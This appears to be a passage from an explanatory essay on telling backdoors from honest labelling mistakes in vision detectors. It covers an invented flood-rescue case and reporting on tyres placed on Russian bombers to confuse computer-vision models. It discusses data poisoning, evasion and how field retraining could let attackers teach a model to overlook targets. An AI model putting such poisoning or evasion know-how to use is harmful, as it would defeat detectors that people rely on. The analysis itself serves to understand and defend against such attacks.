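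A supplier that won't share its photographs may still provide the model. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work in which testers made tiny changes to clean pictures until a classifier got them wrong. If the classifier had a backdoor, a disproportionate share of the wrong answers fell in the attacker's chosen class. This is a useful clue when a backdoor makes a model mistake one object for another. It is less clear how to apply it to the silver car, which the detector didn't assign to any class.

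None of these tools can establish intent. In the invented case, the supplier finds 140 training photographs of cars with orange crosses, and none of the cars is labelled with a box. Boat crews had sprayed a cross on every car they searched during the last flood. All six labellers had followed instructions to leave out vehicles that needed no further search. The family's roof still had a cross from that flood because they had never cleaned it.

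The detector had therefore learned exactly what a saboteur would have taught it, and unlearning those 140 photographs would probably remove the error, just as it would if they were poisoned. Only the instructions and the spread across all six labellers show that it was an honest mistake. The second labelling found nothing because the second person had followed the same instructions. The remedy is to add the boxes, retrain and test with crosses, and change the instructions so that labellers mark every vehicle.

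### Tyres on Russian bombers

A satellite picture from August 28, 2023 shows a real case that is harder to settle, with car tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Russia's Engels air base. In *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires* (2023), Cotovio and Mezzofiore reported that the tyres might shield the aircraft from drones, stop fragments from an explosion above, or make it harder to see at night. A NATO official believed they were meant to protect against drones but did not know whether they would work.

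A year later, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public event that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (transcript in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024). The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented this as official confirmation of Russia's purpose. But Moore was describing the effect on the models. She did not mention Russia in her example or say why anyone had put the tyres there, and she gave no test results.

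The other evidence about the tyres' purpose is mixed. The War Zone also reports silhouettes of bombers painted on the tarmac at Engels. Paint can't stop fragments, so the silhouettes were presumably meant to deceive. But footage of a Ukrainian attack in June 2025 shows one radar plane with tyres on its wings and another with what look like sandbags, according to The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025). Sandbags fit physical protection at least as well as deception, and the tyres may serve both purposes.

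The drones in that attack hit aircraft covered with tyres, but people were flying them remotely over Russian mobile networks, and a pilot can recognise a bomber with tyres on it. The hits are therefore weak evidence of what a detector would have done alone. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* considers it likely that AI helped with the targeting but notes that nobody has publicly confirmed autonomous strikes.

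If the tyres are there to confuse a vision system, this is evasion, since nothing suggests that Russia tampered with anyone's training data. The target may not even be a trained detector, because The War Zone's explanation is about missile seekers that compare their view with stored images. If a detector wasn't trained on aircraft covered in tyres, its failure would look the same as one caused by unfamiliar conditions. A fair test would photograph the same aircraft with and without tyres, from the same angles, and run both sets through several detectors. This would measure how much the tyres affect detection, but it wouldn't show why they were put there.

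An opponent's later behaviour can provide better evidence of intent. Muddy water doesn't change in response to a better detector, but an opponent can replace the tyres with something else. Moore expected this to happen, and argued that six months is too long to wait for a corrected model. She wanted military users to be able to label new images themselves and have the model retrained on them. This would shorten the delay, but it would also let many more people change the training data. An attacker who got unlabelled pictures of tyre-covered bombers into such an update could teach the new model to overlook them too.
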